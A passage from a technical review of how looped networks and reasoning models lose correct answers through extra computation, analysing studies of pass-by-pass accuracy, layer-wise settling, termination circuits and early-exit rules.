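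TaH most often sends the words "But" and "So" through a second pass. Compressed reasoning models also deviate most from their originals at this kind of word. The extra computation improved TaH's answers, but letting compressed models write more such words in their chains of thought made them perform worse. TaH uses the extra computation to choose the word, whereas in a chain of thought the extra computation follows from a word already chosen.

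Allowing up to four passes raised TaH's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 52.8% to 54.0%, as long as few tokens went beyond the first pass. A three-pass version that spread tokens evenly across one, two and three passes scored 48.6%, barely above the ordinary model's 47.8%.

### Eight looped models, pass by pass

One laboratory fine-tuned TaH and all the competing models, whereas Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight looped models from four families. They read the top prediction after every pass and count a token as decided at the earliest pass after which that prediction stays the same.

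In Parcae, Rec-OLMo and the four Ouro models, 76–89% of answer tokens were decided at the first pass. In LoopUS, only 33% were decided at the first pass, but 96% were decided after the second. Huginn also started at 33% and took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%.

This measure compares each pass with the model's own final choice, so it doesn't measure whether that choice was correct. It also doesn't show that one pass would be enough. If 80% of tokens are settled on the first pass, then in a 100-token answer the first pass alone would have favoured a different token at about 20 positions, and one different token can change everything after it. The researchers measured this on answers generated with all passes, so every token followed text the full loop had produced.

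They measured accuracy on the prompts, where the next token is known. The last column below is the share of tokens that at least one pass predicted correctly, minus the accuracy at the last pass.

| Next-token accuracy on prompts (%) | First pass | Best pass | Last pass | Right at some pass, wrong at the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 7.1 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 10.5 |
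| Ouro-2.6B | 56.1 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 4.4 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 47.6 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 9.3 |
| LoopUS | 24.0 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 2.9 |
| Parcae | 36.8 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 5.2 |
| Huginn | 45.4 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 8.3 |
| Rec-OLMo | 43.7 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 4.0 |

None of these figures shows a looped model losing the answer to a question, because they measure how accurately the model predicts the words of the prompt rather than whether it solves the problem. Predicting that "apples" will follow "How many" has little to do with counting apples, and often nobody could know the next word in advance.

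With that limit, the clearest decline is in the two Thinking models, which are versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning. Their log-loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives the actual next token a higher probability, was 5% higher at the last pass than at the first in the smaller model and 22% higher in the larger one. The results by dataset are more mixed than Olszowiec and colleagues' summary, which says the models get worse with every iteration. On passages from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, both Thinking models predicted the text better at the last pass than at the first. Tuning a model to write chains of thought may also have shifted its later passes away from predicting the user's words and towards working out what to write next.

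The researchers ran all the Ouro models for six passes, two more than in training. The base versions did best at the third or fourth pass and then declined, so part of their decline comes from running them for more passes than they were trained for. Huginn ran for 16 passes, half its training average of 32, and improved until it levelled off.

Huginn nevertheless has one of the highest figures in the last column. Only 2.5% of its tokens were right at the first pass and wrong at the last, so most of the 8.3% were right only at passes in between. Its top prediction changes about one and a half times per token, and a model that predicts several different words in turn will often include the right one by chance.

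A majority vote over the passes beat the last pass in all four Ouro models, by 3.1 points in the smaller Thinking model, because it gives less weight to the harmful late passes. It never beat the best single pass, and unlike an oracle, it can't recover a right answer that appeared in only one or two passes.

The looped models also changed their predictions about as often on easy problems as on hard ones. From the easiest to the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the number of changes in the top prediction varied by less than 0.08 per token. Only Huginn showed a clear effect of difficulty, and only in arithmetic, where it changed its prediction more often as the numbers got longer.

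### Solved puzzles that come undone

Sudoku tests problem solving directly because nobody fills in 50 empty cells correctly by luck. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) studied TRM, a looped network with 7 million parameters that solves puzzles without writing text. They let it update its grid 72 times, with 26 layer computations per update. The share of puzzles it solved peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates and fell to 58.1% by the end.

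The net decline is much smaller than the changes in either direction. Between updates 36 and 72, TRM changed its cell predictions 77 times per puzzle, yet the number of wrong cells rose by only 0.21. Of the cells that were right at update 36, 20.9% became wrong at least once afterwards. On puzzles it had completely solved, TRM began to lose the solution after nine more updates, and after 36 more it had lost 19.7% of them. These are the clearest losses of a correct answer in any of the models discussed so far, because TRM had predicted every cell correctly before it lost the solution.

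Li and colleagues blame the way that a plain loop connects its passes. Each pass replaces the whole state with its new output, so one noisy update can overwrite correct deductions, and later passes have only the damaged state to work from. Their alternative, InfiLoop, moves the state only part of the way towards the new output z(t):

h(t) = h(t−1) + g(t) · (z(t) − h(t−1))

A plain loop has g(t) = 1. In InfiLoop, the step size is

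g(t) = e(t) / (β · D(t−1) + e(t))

where e(t) is a weight that the model learns to give each output according to its content, D(t−1) is the accumulated weight of earlier outputs, and β makes older outputs count for less. If every output has the same weight, the step settles at 0.56. From there, an output with half the usual weight would move the state 39% of the way, and one with eight times the usual weight would move it 91%.

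The trained model used both ends of this range. Its steps averaged about 0.40 while it searched for a solution and jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the grid. It lost none of its solved puzzles over the next 36 updates.

InfiLoop preserves a solved grid without rejecting new outputs. The block, trained together with this connection, has learned to output almost the same state once the grid is solved. Within six updates of reaching the solution, the step size is back at 0.56, but the state changes by only 0.3% per update. The block's new outputs must therefore differ from the state by only about 0.5%.

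A model that keeps old results also needs to give them less weight as they age. When the researchers fixed β at 1, so that age no longer reduced an output's weight, the model solved 38% of the puzzles. It solved 74% when they fixed β at 0.55 and 82% when it learned β from that starting point. A grid from early in the search is mostly wrong, and a model that gives it full weight carries its errors forward.

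The paper reports that InfiLoop keeps improving beyond 20,000 steps, where each step is one layer computation. It solved 90.9% of the puzzles at 1,872 layers, 92.4% at 3,744 and 92.74% at 24,960, so the last 21,000 layers added about 0.3 points. More surprisingly, a copy of TRM that Li and colleagues retrained with its original published recipe solved 83.65% of the puzzles at 24,960 layers, far more than the 58.1% of the copy that declined. In another test, however, TRM lost 15–20% of its solved grids between updates 36 and 72. A plain loop can evidently lose individual solutions without losing overall accuracy, because it finds others or finds the same ones again.

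### Guiding the passes in between

*LoopMTP* (Shomali, Frey and colleagues, 2026) gives two causes for latent overthinking. One is again overwriting, and the other is that training usually scores only the last pass and gives the earlier ones no guidance. To counter overwriting, the paper's language model, which has about 260 million parameters, predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the outputs of all passes, with weights that depend on the content. To address the lack of guidance, training adds a signal that, from the second pass onward, pulls the state after pass t towards the vector of the token t positions ahead.

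On seven general benchmarks, the model averaged 50.0% with nine passes, compared with 46.3% for a slightly larger model without a loop. Removing either change hurt performance most in mathematics. Without the additional signal, predictions of mathematical text got steadily worse as the number of passes grew. When the model used only the output of its last pass, more passes either failed to improve the predictions or made them worse.

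A version trained only on mathematics solved 19.0% of the word problems in GSM8K, compared with 7.1% for a model without a loop. But at some numbers of passes, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Shomali and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of passes, with one random seed each, so some of these changes may come from differences between models rather than from answers being lost within a loop.

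The additional signal also gives reason to doubt that every pass of a loop is easy to read. If the state after the third pass predicts the token three positions ahead, applying the output matrix to it gives that later token. If that token differs from the next one, the mismatch would look like an error that the last pass corrects.

### Updates that go too far

InfiLoop takes smaller steps, which helps if the updates of a plain loop tend to overshoot. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, tested how often they do. They ran Ouro and Huginn on mathematics and commonsense questions and measured how one more pass changed the log probability of the reference answer. They then moved the state only a fraction α of the way from its old position to its new one and measured again. For small steps, the gain is approximately

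gain(α) = A·α + Q·α²

where A is the initial slope and Q reflects how the slope changes along the way. Suppose A = 2 and Q = −3. The full step gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the pass does harm. A quarter step gives 0.5 − 0.19 = +0.31, and the best step, at α = −A/(2Q) = 1/3, gives +0.33. Guo and colleagues call this a finite-step failure, meaning that the update starts in a helpful direction but goes too far.

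Finite-step failures occurred in all nine combinations of model and task, but they were never most of the harmful updates. Their share ranged from 1.4% for Huginn on commonsense questions to 49.2% for Ouro-1.4B on MATH-500. The other harmful updates did not point in a helpful direction, so shortening them would at best have reduced the damage.

In four sets of questions, a quarter step turned 72–83% of the finite-step failures into gains, but the gains were small. On MATH-500, a more careful choice of step size turned all 179 of Ouro-1.4B's failures into gains, but raised the log probability per token by an average of only 0.001, which multiplies the probability by 1.001. The harm from the extra pass was also small, averaging 0.009 over all 500 questions. A change of that size would rarely alter the model's answer, and the models didn't write answers in this experiment.

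Choosing the step size this way also requires the reference answer, and keeping the old state whenever the new one is worse gives most of the benefit. In the main tests, the extra pass was Ouro's fifth, one more than it was trained with. The results show that overshooting happens, but not that it is the main reason loops lose answers.

### When another pass does harm

Whether another pass helps depends on two rates and on how often the model is already right. Let p be accuracy before the pass, b the share of right predictions that it breaks, and f the share of wrong ones that it corrects. Accuracy afterwards is

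p · (1 − b) + (1 − p) · f

which is lower than p whenever p is above f / (f + b). The two-state model of drift in chains of thought settles at the same value. For the following table, everything after the first pass counts as one step.

| (%) | Accuracy after first pass | Right predictions broken | Wrong predictions corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-style model of Fu and colleagues | 73.1 | 2.9 | 32.3 | 92 |
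| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4 | 4.5 | 15.0 | 77 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4 | 18.8 | 13.6 | 42 |
| Huginn | 45.4 | 5.5 | 35.0 | 86 |

Of the four, only Ouro-1.4B-Thinking starts above its break-even point, and only it gets worse. It has the same architecture as Ouro-1.4B and made the same six passes, so the extra computation can't explain the difference. The reasoning training must have changed the two rates, at least for reading prompts.

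Other comparisons at equal depth give similar results. TRM loses grids it has already solved, while InfiLoop keeps its solutions. LoopMTP's predictions of mathematical text improve up to seven passes with the additional training signal but get worse without it. Whether more passes do harm therefore depends heavily on how a model learns and combines its updates.

Extra passes can still make correct predictions wrong. A pass can't improve a prediction that is already right, so on those tokens only b matters. If a group of easy tokens is right 99% of the time after one pass, the Ouro-style model would lose accuracy on them by continuing, unless it changes their correct predictions to wrong ones much less often than its average of 2.9%. This is the argument for stopping early on most tokens, as TaH does. InfiLoop instead drives b close to zero for finished grids, so the remaining passes waste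 computation but do no harm.

The effect of training is harder to separate from the effect of the connection between passes, because the researchers usually changed both. InfiLoop's block learned its updates with the new connection in place, and the retrained TRM shows how much a different training recipe can achieve with the old connection. In one exception, Li and colleagues removed InfiLoop's content-based weights only at test time. Accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points, so the way the model combines its passes matters even after training. Accuracy fell by about as much when they removed them during training, so the block didn't learn to make up for their absence.

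## What the layers do while a reasoning model writes its chain of thought

A reasoning model runs all its layers once for every token of its chain, so a reversal across layers could cause a reversal in the text. Suppose the model's chain has been heading towards the answer "krill", but the model then writes "herring". In that word's forward pass, "krill" may still have ranked first in the middle layers until the late layers put "herring" ahead. The model would then have lost its original answer within a single column of the grid.

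Other causes would produce the same text. Earlier sentences may have misled the model, in which case "herring" could rank first at every layer. Or "krill" may rank first even at the last layer, and the model writes "herring" only because it samples tokens at random. The token that changes the chain's direction also may not be an answer. It could be the "two" in the false statement about the wall in the brick example, and it may be "wait" in other chains.

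### How deep in the stack a token settles

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured how late in the stack a model arrives at each token it writes. They applied the logit lens to every layer and compared the probabilities at layer l, p(l), with those at the last layer, p(L), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(l) = H((p(l) + p(L)) / 2) − H(p(l)) / 2 − H(p(L)) / 2

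H is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when the two layers make the same prediction and 1 when their predictions have no token in common.

A token's settling layer is the first layer at which D is 0.5 or less. Chen and colleagues call a token a deep-thinking token if its settling layer is at least 85% of the way up the stack, which means layer 31 or later in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response, so a 1,000-token response with 150 of them has a ratio of 15%.

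In one response, the model's predictions for words such as "and" and "is" often settled in shallow layers, while its predictions for the answer and for tokens after "+" or "=" settled in deeper layers. After the model had written the answer "13" once, the number gradually appeared in earlier layers. A wrong answer may also become easier to predict once the chain has stated it.

To relate the ratio to accuracy, the researchers tested eight model configurations on four benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. They sampled 25 responses per question. For each of the 32 combinations of configuration and benchmark, they sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and calculated the correlation between ratio and average accuracy across the groups. They did the same for other measures.

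| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty, the best of the confidence measures | 0.605 |
| Average log probability of the tokens | 0.527 |
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |

The ratio's correlation was negative in only 2 of the 32 combinations. Length had a negative correlation in 29, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting.

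Correlations across five group averages look stronger than correlations across individual responses, because averaging removes most of the variation. Five unrelated pairs of numbers would also give a correlation of at least 0.69, positive or negative, about one time in five. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for 30 positive results out of 32, even though the results aren't independent, since the combinations share models and questions.

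Question difficulty could explain more of the pattern, since each group mixes responses to easy and hard questions. Hard questions lead to longer chains and more errors. If the extra text is mostly routine and settles early, those chains will also have a low ratio.

A second test avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same question. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest ratio in the first 50 tokens and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting, the vote scored 94.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 92.7% for a vote over all 48 responses and 87.3% for a vote over the half with the highest self-certainty. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain over the full vote is less than one problem. On GPQA Diamond, selecting by self-certainty scored 76.0% and selecting by the ratio scored 74.7%.

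### Late revision as effort and as damage

Chen and colleagues interpret late revision as effort that helps the model, whereas Halawi and colleagues found late layers that made answers worse. Both can be right. In Fu and colleagues' two-pass loop, the second pass corrected about four times as many tokens as it made wrong. If the late layers of a reasoning model have a similar ratio of corrections to new errors, responses with more late revision will be more accurate on average, even though some revisions replace correct predictions with wrong ones.

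The deep-thinking ratio can't separate the two because it compares each layer with the last layer and never with the right answer. Suppose each of the following tokens settles at layer 33 of 36, and krill is correct:

| Prediction at layer 25 | Prediction at the last layer | What the late layers did |
|---|---|---|
| Herring | Krill | Corrected an error |
| No clear favourite | Krill | Finished the computation |
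| Krill | Herring | Replaced the right answer |

All three raise the ratio equally. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, each adds 0.1 percentage points, so the one reversal that makes the answer wrong hardly changes the ratio.

The ratio can also miss a reversal. In the earlier two-word example, "krill" had a probability of 88% at layer 60 and 12% at the top. The divergence between those predictions is 0.47, which is below the threshold, so the token counts as settled at layer 60 even though the more likely word changed after that layer. The definition also uses the first layer whose prediction is close to the final one. If the prediction is close to the final "herring" at layer 10, switches to "krill" at layer 25 and returns to "herring" at the top, the token counts as settled at layer 10.

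Other measurements of late computation have the same gap. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) studies soft thinking, in which a model takes a weighted blend of candidate tokens as input instead of a single token. When a blend contained two tokens with different meanings, it found traces of both continuations in the first two or three layers. The leading token's continuation then grew stronger through the later layers while the other faded. This pruning would be harmful if the weaker token were the right one, but the measurement tracks only which token leads, not whether that token is right.

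*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) maps how much a model's internal vectors change from layer to layer and from token to token, and compares these changes in correct and incorrect responses. The size of a change doesn't show which answer the change favours.

Researchers could reconcile the two interpretations by recording whether the earlier prediction was right, as Fu and colleagues did for their two passes. Most tokens in a chain have no single correct value, so researchers would have to use those that do, such as the number after an equals sign. If late layers corrected many of these numbers and broke few, late revision would be useful overall but still cause some of the lost answers. Researchers would also need to check the logit lens, because a token can seem to settle late when the lens fails to decode the middle layers.

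### The same depth for each token

Training a model to write long chains could make it use more of its layers for each token. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested this by comparing Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. They define effective depth as the layer at which a network shifts from building up new content to refining what it has, and they locate it in three ways:

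- **Direction of updates:** the layer at which contributions stop partly cancelling the residual stream, on average, and start to reinforce it.
- **Divergence:** the layer at which the logit lens prediction has closed half of its largest gap to the final prediction.
- **Overlap:** the first layer whose five top tokens overlap with the final top five by more than 30%.

The following table gives the effective depth on AIME 2024 problems, with the base model first and the reasoning version second.

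| Model size | Total layers | Direction of updates | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16, 17 | 23, 24 | 23, 24 |
| 7B | 28 | 16, 16 | 23, 24 | 24, 24 |
| 14B | 48 | 30, 30 | 42, 41 | 45, 44 |
| 32B | 64 | 46, 46 | 59, 57 | 60, 58 |

The differences are at most two layers and go in both directions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning versions do better because they write longer text, not because they compute more deeply for each token. Effective depth also stayed much the same from HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, to competition mathematics.

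Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit lens measures are somewhat unstable. On GSM8K, for example, the divergence measure puts the effective depth of the 1.5B reasoning model at layer 1, compared with layer 22 for its base model.

These findings don't contradict the correlations that Chen and colleagues report. Two responses from the same model can differ in how many tokens settle late, even if training left the model's average depth unchanged. Refinement in the second half of the network can also cause a late reversal, since a small adjustment can change the answer when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

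### When the answer forms

A middle layer can hold the right answer at the turning token only if the model has computed it by then. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) investigated when models compute the answers to problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" by training a separate probe for every layer and token position to predict each variable's value.

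In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe anywhere in the question predicted B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9%. During the chain, probes for both values reached 100% accuracy. They became accurate a few tokens before the model wrote each value, so the model seems to have computed the values while writing the chain. Nine models behaved similarly on this type of problem.

The researchers then copied in internal states from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Replacing states within the chain could change the final answer to that of the other problem, but replacing states within the question had little effect. The answer depended most on the equation in which it appeared and on the latest equation that stated a value it needed. This dependence on recent text helps explain how one false statement in a chain can lead to a wrong answer.

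They also looked at errors by Llama-3.2-3B, and often found that a probe had read the correct value at an earlier token. This is close to a lost answer observed in the model's activations, but the probe read the correct value at an earlier point in the text, not in the middle layers of the forward pass that produced the wrong value. They say the cause of the errors remains unclear.

An answer that needs only recall can form much sooner than one that needs several steps of arithmetic. *MicroLens* (2026) gives the example of a question about an Australian landmark, which Gemma-3-4B-it had to answer with "Canberra". The logit lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 27 of 34, before the model had written "Australia" or any other part of its reasoning. In such a case, the model can lose an answer it already had while writing its chain of thought.

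A model's internal state can also indicate whether a chain of thought will succeed, even if that state doesn't contain the answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, recorded before the models had written anything. On three sets of mathematics problems, the classifiers predicted whether a chain would succeed with 60% to 76.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

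Much of the internal classifier's success could come from detecting how hard the question is. BERT, a language model given only the text of the question, scored 69.1% on the problems where the internal classifier scored 76.4%. The internal states therefore added some information, but the comparison doesn't show that this information was a partial solution. Giving the classifier more of the chain brought no significant improvement in two of the six combinations of model and dataset.

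### What makes the model stop

If a reasoning model has its answer early, something must keep it from ending the chain. An informal analysis of Qwen3-1.7B, published online in 2026, traces the stopping decision to a small group of late MLPs, which its author calls the termination circuit.

The study first used forced answers to find the earliest point from which the model's answer was correct and stayed correct. The summary of results puts this point about halfway through the chain for most of the GSM8K problems that the model solved, but a later passage gives a median of about 30%. The model then kept writing until it stated the answer, when the score of the marker that ends its reasoning jumped.

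One MLP, in layer 27 of 28, supplied about 40% of the marker's logit when the model stopped, and eight components supplied 71%. An experiment tested what triggers these components by taking the sentence in which the model had announced its final answer and inserting versions of it earlier in the chain.

| Inserted sentence | Chains in which the model then stopped |
|---|---|
| The model's correct answer, after the answer had settled | 94% |
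| The model's correct answer, before it had settled | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| Random text without an answer | 0% |

The paper concludes that the circuit compares the stated answer with one the model has computed internally. On this account, wasteful overthinking happens because nothing makes the model state its answer sooner. Switching off the top four MLPs at the ends of sentences left the model unable to stop, although its text remained coherent. Copying the internal state from the real stopping point to an earlier sentence made the model stop there about 99% of the time. The paper also reports late MLPs with the same role in Qwen3-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral-Small.

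The insertion test is good evidence that stopping depends on the value stated and on when the model states it. It is weaker evidence that the model compares that value with a hidden answer, because by the time an answer has settled, the text may contain working that supports it, and the model could be checking the inserted sentence against that text. The share of the logit that comes from late MLPs also leaves out indirect effects. For example, an earlier attention head may bring in the stated number, and an MLP may then turn the match into a higher score for the marker. Copying the full internal state from the stopping point should transfer the decision almost by definition.

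The study excludes harmful overthinking by requiring the answer to stay correct once it has settled. But its account implies that a model that has computed krill and then writes that the answer is herring should rarely stop. If a chain does end on herring, the model should therefore have lost krill internally before it stopped. Reading the layers at that point could test this.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes a related explanation from earlier research that overthinking often starts when a model's first, intuitive answer conflicts with its later reasoning. This conflict could also keep the termination circuit from ending the chain.

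The length of a chain also depends partly on the question. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens from a model's internal state just before the first reasoning token. The predictions correlated with the actual numbers at above 0.8 across models of several sizes. They interpret this as planning, though the probe could be detecting the question's difficulty, which affects length.

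They also tested whether such a signal influences length. They averaged the model's internal states for hard questions and for easy ones, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's state or subtracted it. Subtracting it shortened the chains and generally lowered accuracy. Adding a moderate amount raised the average score of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three mathematics benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.8%, so the additional reasoning must have gained more correct answers than it lost.

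Sheng and colleagues found that their direction works by changing the score (logit) of the marker that ends the reasoning. The termination study found no single direction that made the model stop at an ordinary sentence, and the best one recovered only about 20% of the effect of copying the whole state. The two results are compatible, because a small shift at every token can change the length of a chain without forcing a stop at any particular place. For example, a model with a 1% chance of stopping after each sentence writes 100 sentences on average. Adding 0.5 to the marker's logit raises that chance to 1.6% and cuts the average to about 61 sentences.

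### Reading the layers where the text turns

None of these studies reads every layer at the token where a reasoning model abandons a correct answer and then alters the late layers to see whether the model keeps the answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) provide the closest causal evidence in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They had two ordinary instruction-tuned models solve GSM8K problems with a chain of thought, then copied the vector of a single token from the chain into a run in which the model had to answer directly.

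Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain of thought and 8.7% without one. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that the model had got wrong with a chain of thought. Patches from middle and late layers worked more often than those from early layers.

This doesn't mean that the failed chains had found the answer and lost it, because a chain of 150 tokens allows about 2,400 patches and only one has to work. When random vectors of the same size replaced the successful ones, 20.7% of those patches still worked.

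The patched model could also write out new reasoning. Patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model wrote a full chain, but only 10.8% when it gave just an answer. Vectors from the first quarter of the original chain worked best, although the model had probably not finished the problem by then. Many patches may therefore have led the model to attempt the problem again, which would often succeed because Llama solves most of these problems when it reasons.

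A direct test needs chains that really do lose an answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, offer a way to find them. They took 379 points at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave a correct forced answer on MATH-500, without considering how the original chain ended, and sampled four continuations from each. The continuations were wrong 3.6% of the time, or about 55 out of 1,516. All of these losses came from 31 of the points, so researchers could concentrate on a few problems. The test could then run as follows:

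1. Sample many continuations from those points and collect the ones that end on a wrong answer.
2. Find the turning token in each by sampling again from successive positions. If 80% of continuations end on krill just before a token and 20% do just after it, that token turned the chain.
3. In the forward pass that produced the token, compare its score at every layer with that of an alternative that would have kept the answer, such as "krill" in place of "herring".
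4. Repeat the pass with late attention heads or MLPs switched off, or with their outputs copied from a pass that chose the alternative. Then let the model write the rest of the chain normally.

If "krill" led in the middle layers and the change to the late layers made more chains end on "krill", layer-wise overthinking would have caused the loss in the text. If "herring" led at every layer, the text the model had already written would be the cause. If "krill" still led at the last layer, sampling would have caused the switch to "herring". When the turning token is "wait", the alternative could be the marker that ends the reasoning or the most common next word in successful continuations.

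The experiment would need the same intervention at tokens where a chain corrects an error. If switching off the late components prevented as many corrections as losses, it would not improve the model. The experiment would also need more than one way to read the layers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens to track the answer at each step of a chain, and compared the results with those from Patchscopes, a method that decodes a vector by inserting it into another prompt. At middle depth, the two methods agreed on only 75.6% of steps.

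Researchers could start with a simpler case that doesn't require a search for the turning token. At 90 of their points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model claims to have made an error and gives a wrong number as the correct answer. Immediately afterwards, the forced answer was right 32.2% of the time and matched the inserted number 64.4% of the time. But when the model continued reasoning, it ended on the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

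The model therefore still had what it needed to find the right answer, either in its earlier text or in the stored states of earlier tokens. The forced answer follows a misleading cue, much as late attention heads in GPT-J copied false labels. Zhou and colleagues didn't examine the layers, but if the middle layers still favoured the right number and the late heads replaced it, switching off those heads should restore the correct forced answer.

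## Which remedies carry over from layers to chains of thought

Oracle stopping requires knowing the right answer, so a usable exit rule has to rely on something else, such as the model's confidence. Any such rule will sometimes stop at a wrong answer that further computation would have corrected. Its effect on accuracy is

change in accuracy = R − C

where R is the share of questions on which the rule keeps a right answer that the full computation would have lost, and C is the share on which it cuts off a correction. A rule that rescues 5 answers in 100 and cuts off 8 corrections lowers accuracy by 3 points. It may still halve the computation, because on most questions the answer is the same either way. The length of the computation therefore measures what a remedy does about waste, and R measures what it does about harm. Most studies publish only the difference between R and C.

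### Stopping at a confident answer

Kaya and colleagues let an image classifier stop at the first small classifier that gives its top category a probability above a threshold. If none does, the network outputs the most confident of its seven predictions. They tested four networks, both with the weights frozen and with the weights retrained alongside the small classifiers.

This rule reduces waste well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 categories, the retrained networks used half the computation of the originals and scored at most 0.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, two of the four retrained networks beat their originals with half the computation, but the worst, ResNet-56, scored 3 points lower.

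The rule does much less to reduce harmful overthinking. Kaya and colleagues report that early exits raise accuracy by up to 8%, a relative gain that matches VGG-16's rise from 58.6% to 63.4% on Tiny ImageNet. But the sixth small classifier of the retrained network scored 63.1% by itself, so nearly all of the gain came from retraining. With frozen weights, early exits raised accuracy to 60.4% at best, recovering about 2 of the 16 points that VGG-16 loses to harmful overthinking.

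The rule misses most of these answers because their confidence is too low to trigger an exit. Right answers that the network later changed to wrong ones had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other right answers. A lower threshold would catch more of these answers but would also accept more wrong guesses.

The backdoored network is an exception. With a threshold of 0.8, its accuracy on images with the white square rose from 12% to 84%. A confidence exit can therefore preserve a correct answer if the model reaches high confidence in it before the misleading cue changes the prediction.

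DEER, an exit method for chains of thought, applies the same idea. It makes the model give a trial answer at words such as "wait" and ends the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* compares DEER with a rule that stops when consecutive trial answers agree, and with the paper's own method, PUMA. Each cell below gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, then the percentage of tokens saved after counting those used for trial answers.

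| Exit rule | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 / 0 | 64.3 / 0 | 81.7 / 0 |
| Confidence (DEER) | 57.9 / 22 | 61.2 / −31 | 81.3 / 22 |
| Agreement | 35.1 / 82 | 21.9 / 84 | 23.2 / 91 |
| PUMA | 60.2 / 36 | 64.7 / 20 | 82.5 / 28 |

DEER cut token use by about a fifth in two models and left their accuracy almost unchanged. In the Nemotron model it increased token use, because each trial answer uses tokens even when the model doesn't stop. On GPQA Diamond, that model wrote about four times as many tokens with DEER as without it. Average accuracy didn't rise in any of the three models, so DEER corrected no more answers than it made wrong by stopping too soon.

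The confidence pattern that Kaya and colleagues found also seems to hold in chains, at least in one model. In the fragile-correctness experiment on Gemma 4 12B, most of the right answers that the model later lost had low confidence. A confidence threshold could stop the chain in time to keep the minority that had a probability above 0.9. But Ballon and colleagues found that confidence in wrong answers also rises along a chain, so the threshold would stop some chains at confident errors too.

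### Stopping when the answer stays the same

Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that stops a chain once its forced answer has stayed the same for K lines.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Average lines | Harmful overthinking (%) | Accuracy plus harmful rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 | 76.6 |
| K = 5 | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 | 82.7 |
| K = 2 | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 77.3 |

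They conclude that early stopping reduces waste but raises the harmful rate. The last column, which is not in their table, casts doubt on the harmful rates. By their definition, each total should be the share of questions that the model answered correctly on at least one line. Stopping a chain early only removes lines, so it can't raise that total, yet the total rises by 6 points at K = 5.

Generating new chains for each setting could change the total by chance, but 6 points seems too much for benchmarks that average about 1,000 questions each. The harmful rate might instead be a share of the questions that the model ever got right, as in the paper's comparison of question formats. The totals would then be 74.0%, 78.8% and 73.6%, which would make the figure for K = 2 possible but not the one for K = 5.

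If the accuracies are correct and the chains are the same, the harmful rate is at most 12.3% at K = 5 and 13.4% at K = 2, and it could be lower than the original 10.1%, so the table doesn't show whether the rule reduces harm. But it does show that the corrections the rule cuts off outnumber the correct answers it preserves, by 2.2 percentage points at K = 5 and 3.3 at K = 2.

The rule can keep a right answer only if the model holds it for K lines. If the right answer is krill and the forced answers are krill, herring, herring, a chain with K = 2 stops at herring. It can't return to krill after that, and the question still counts as harmful overthinking.

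Agreement rules reduce accuracy far more on mathematics and science. In the comparison above, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%, and it solved none of the AIME problems under this rule. The difference is probably due to how much the reasoning contributes. On most of Caldarella and colleagues' image benchmarks, the models did nearly as well without a chain, so stopping early had little effect on accuracy. On a competition problem, the first few forced answers are often the same wrong guess, so the rule stops the chain before the model reaches the right answer.

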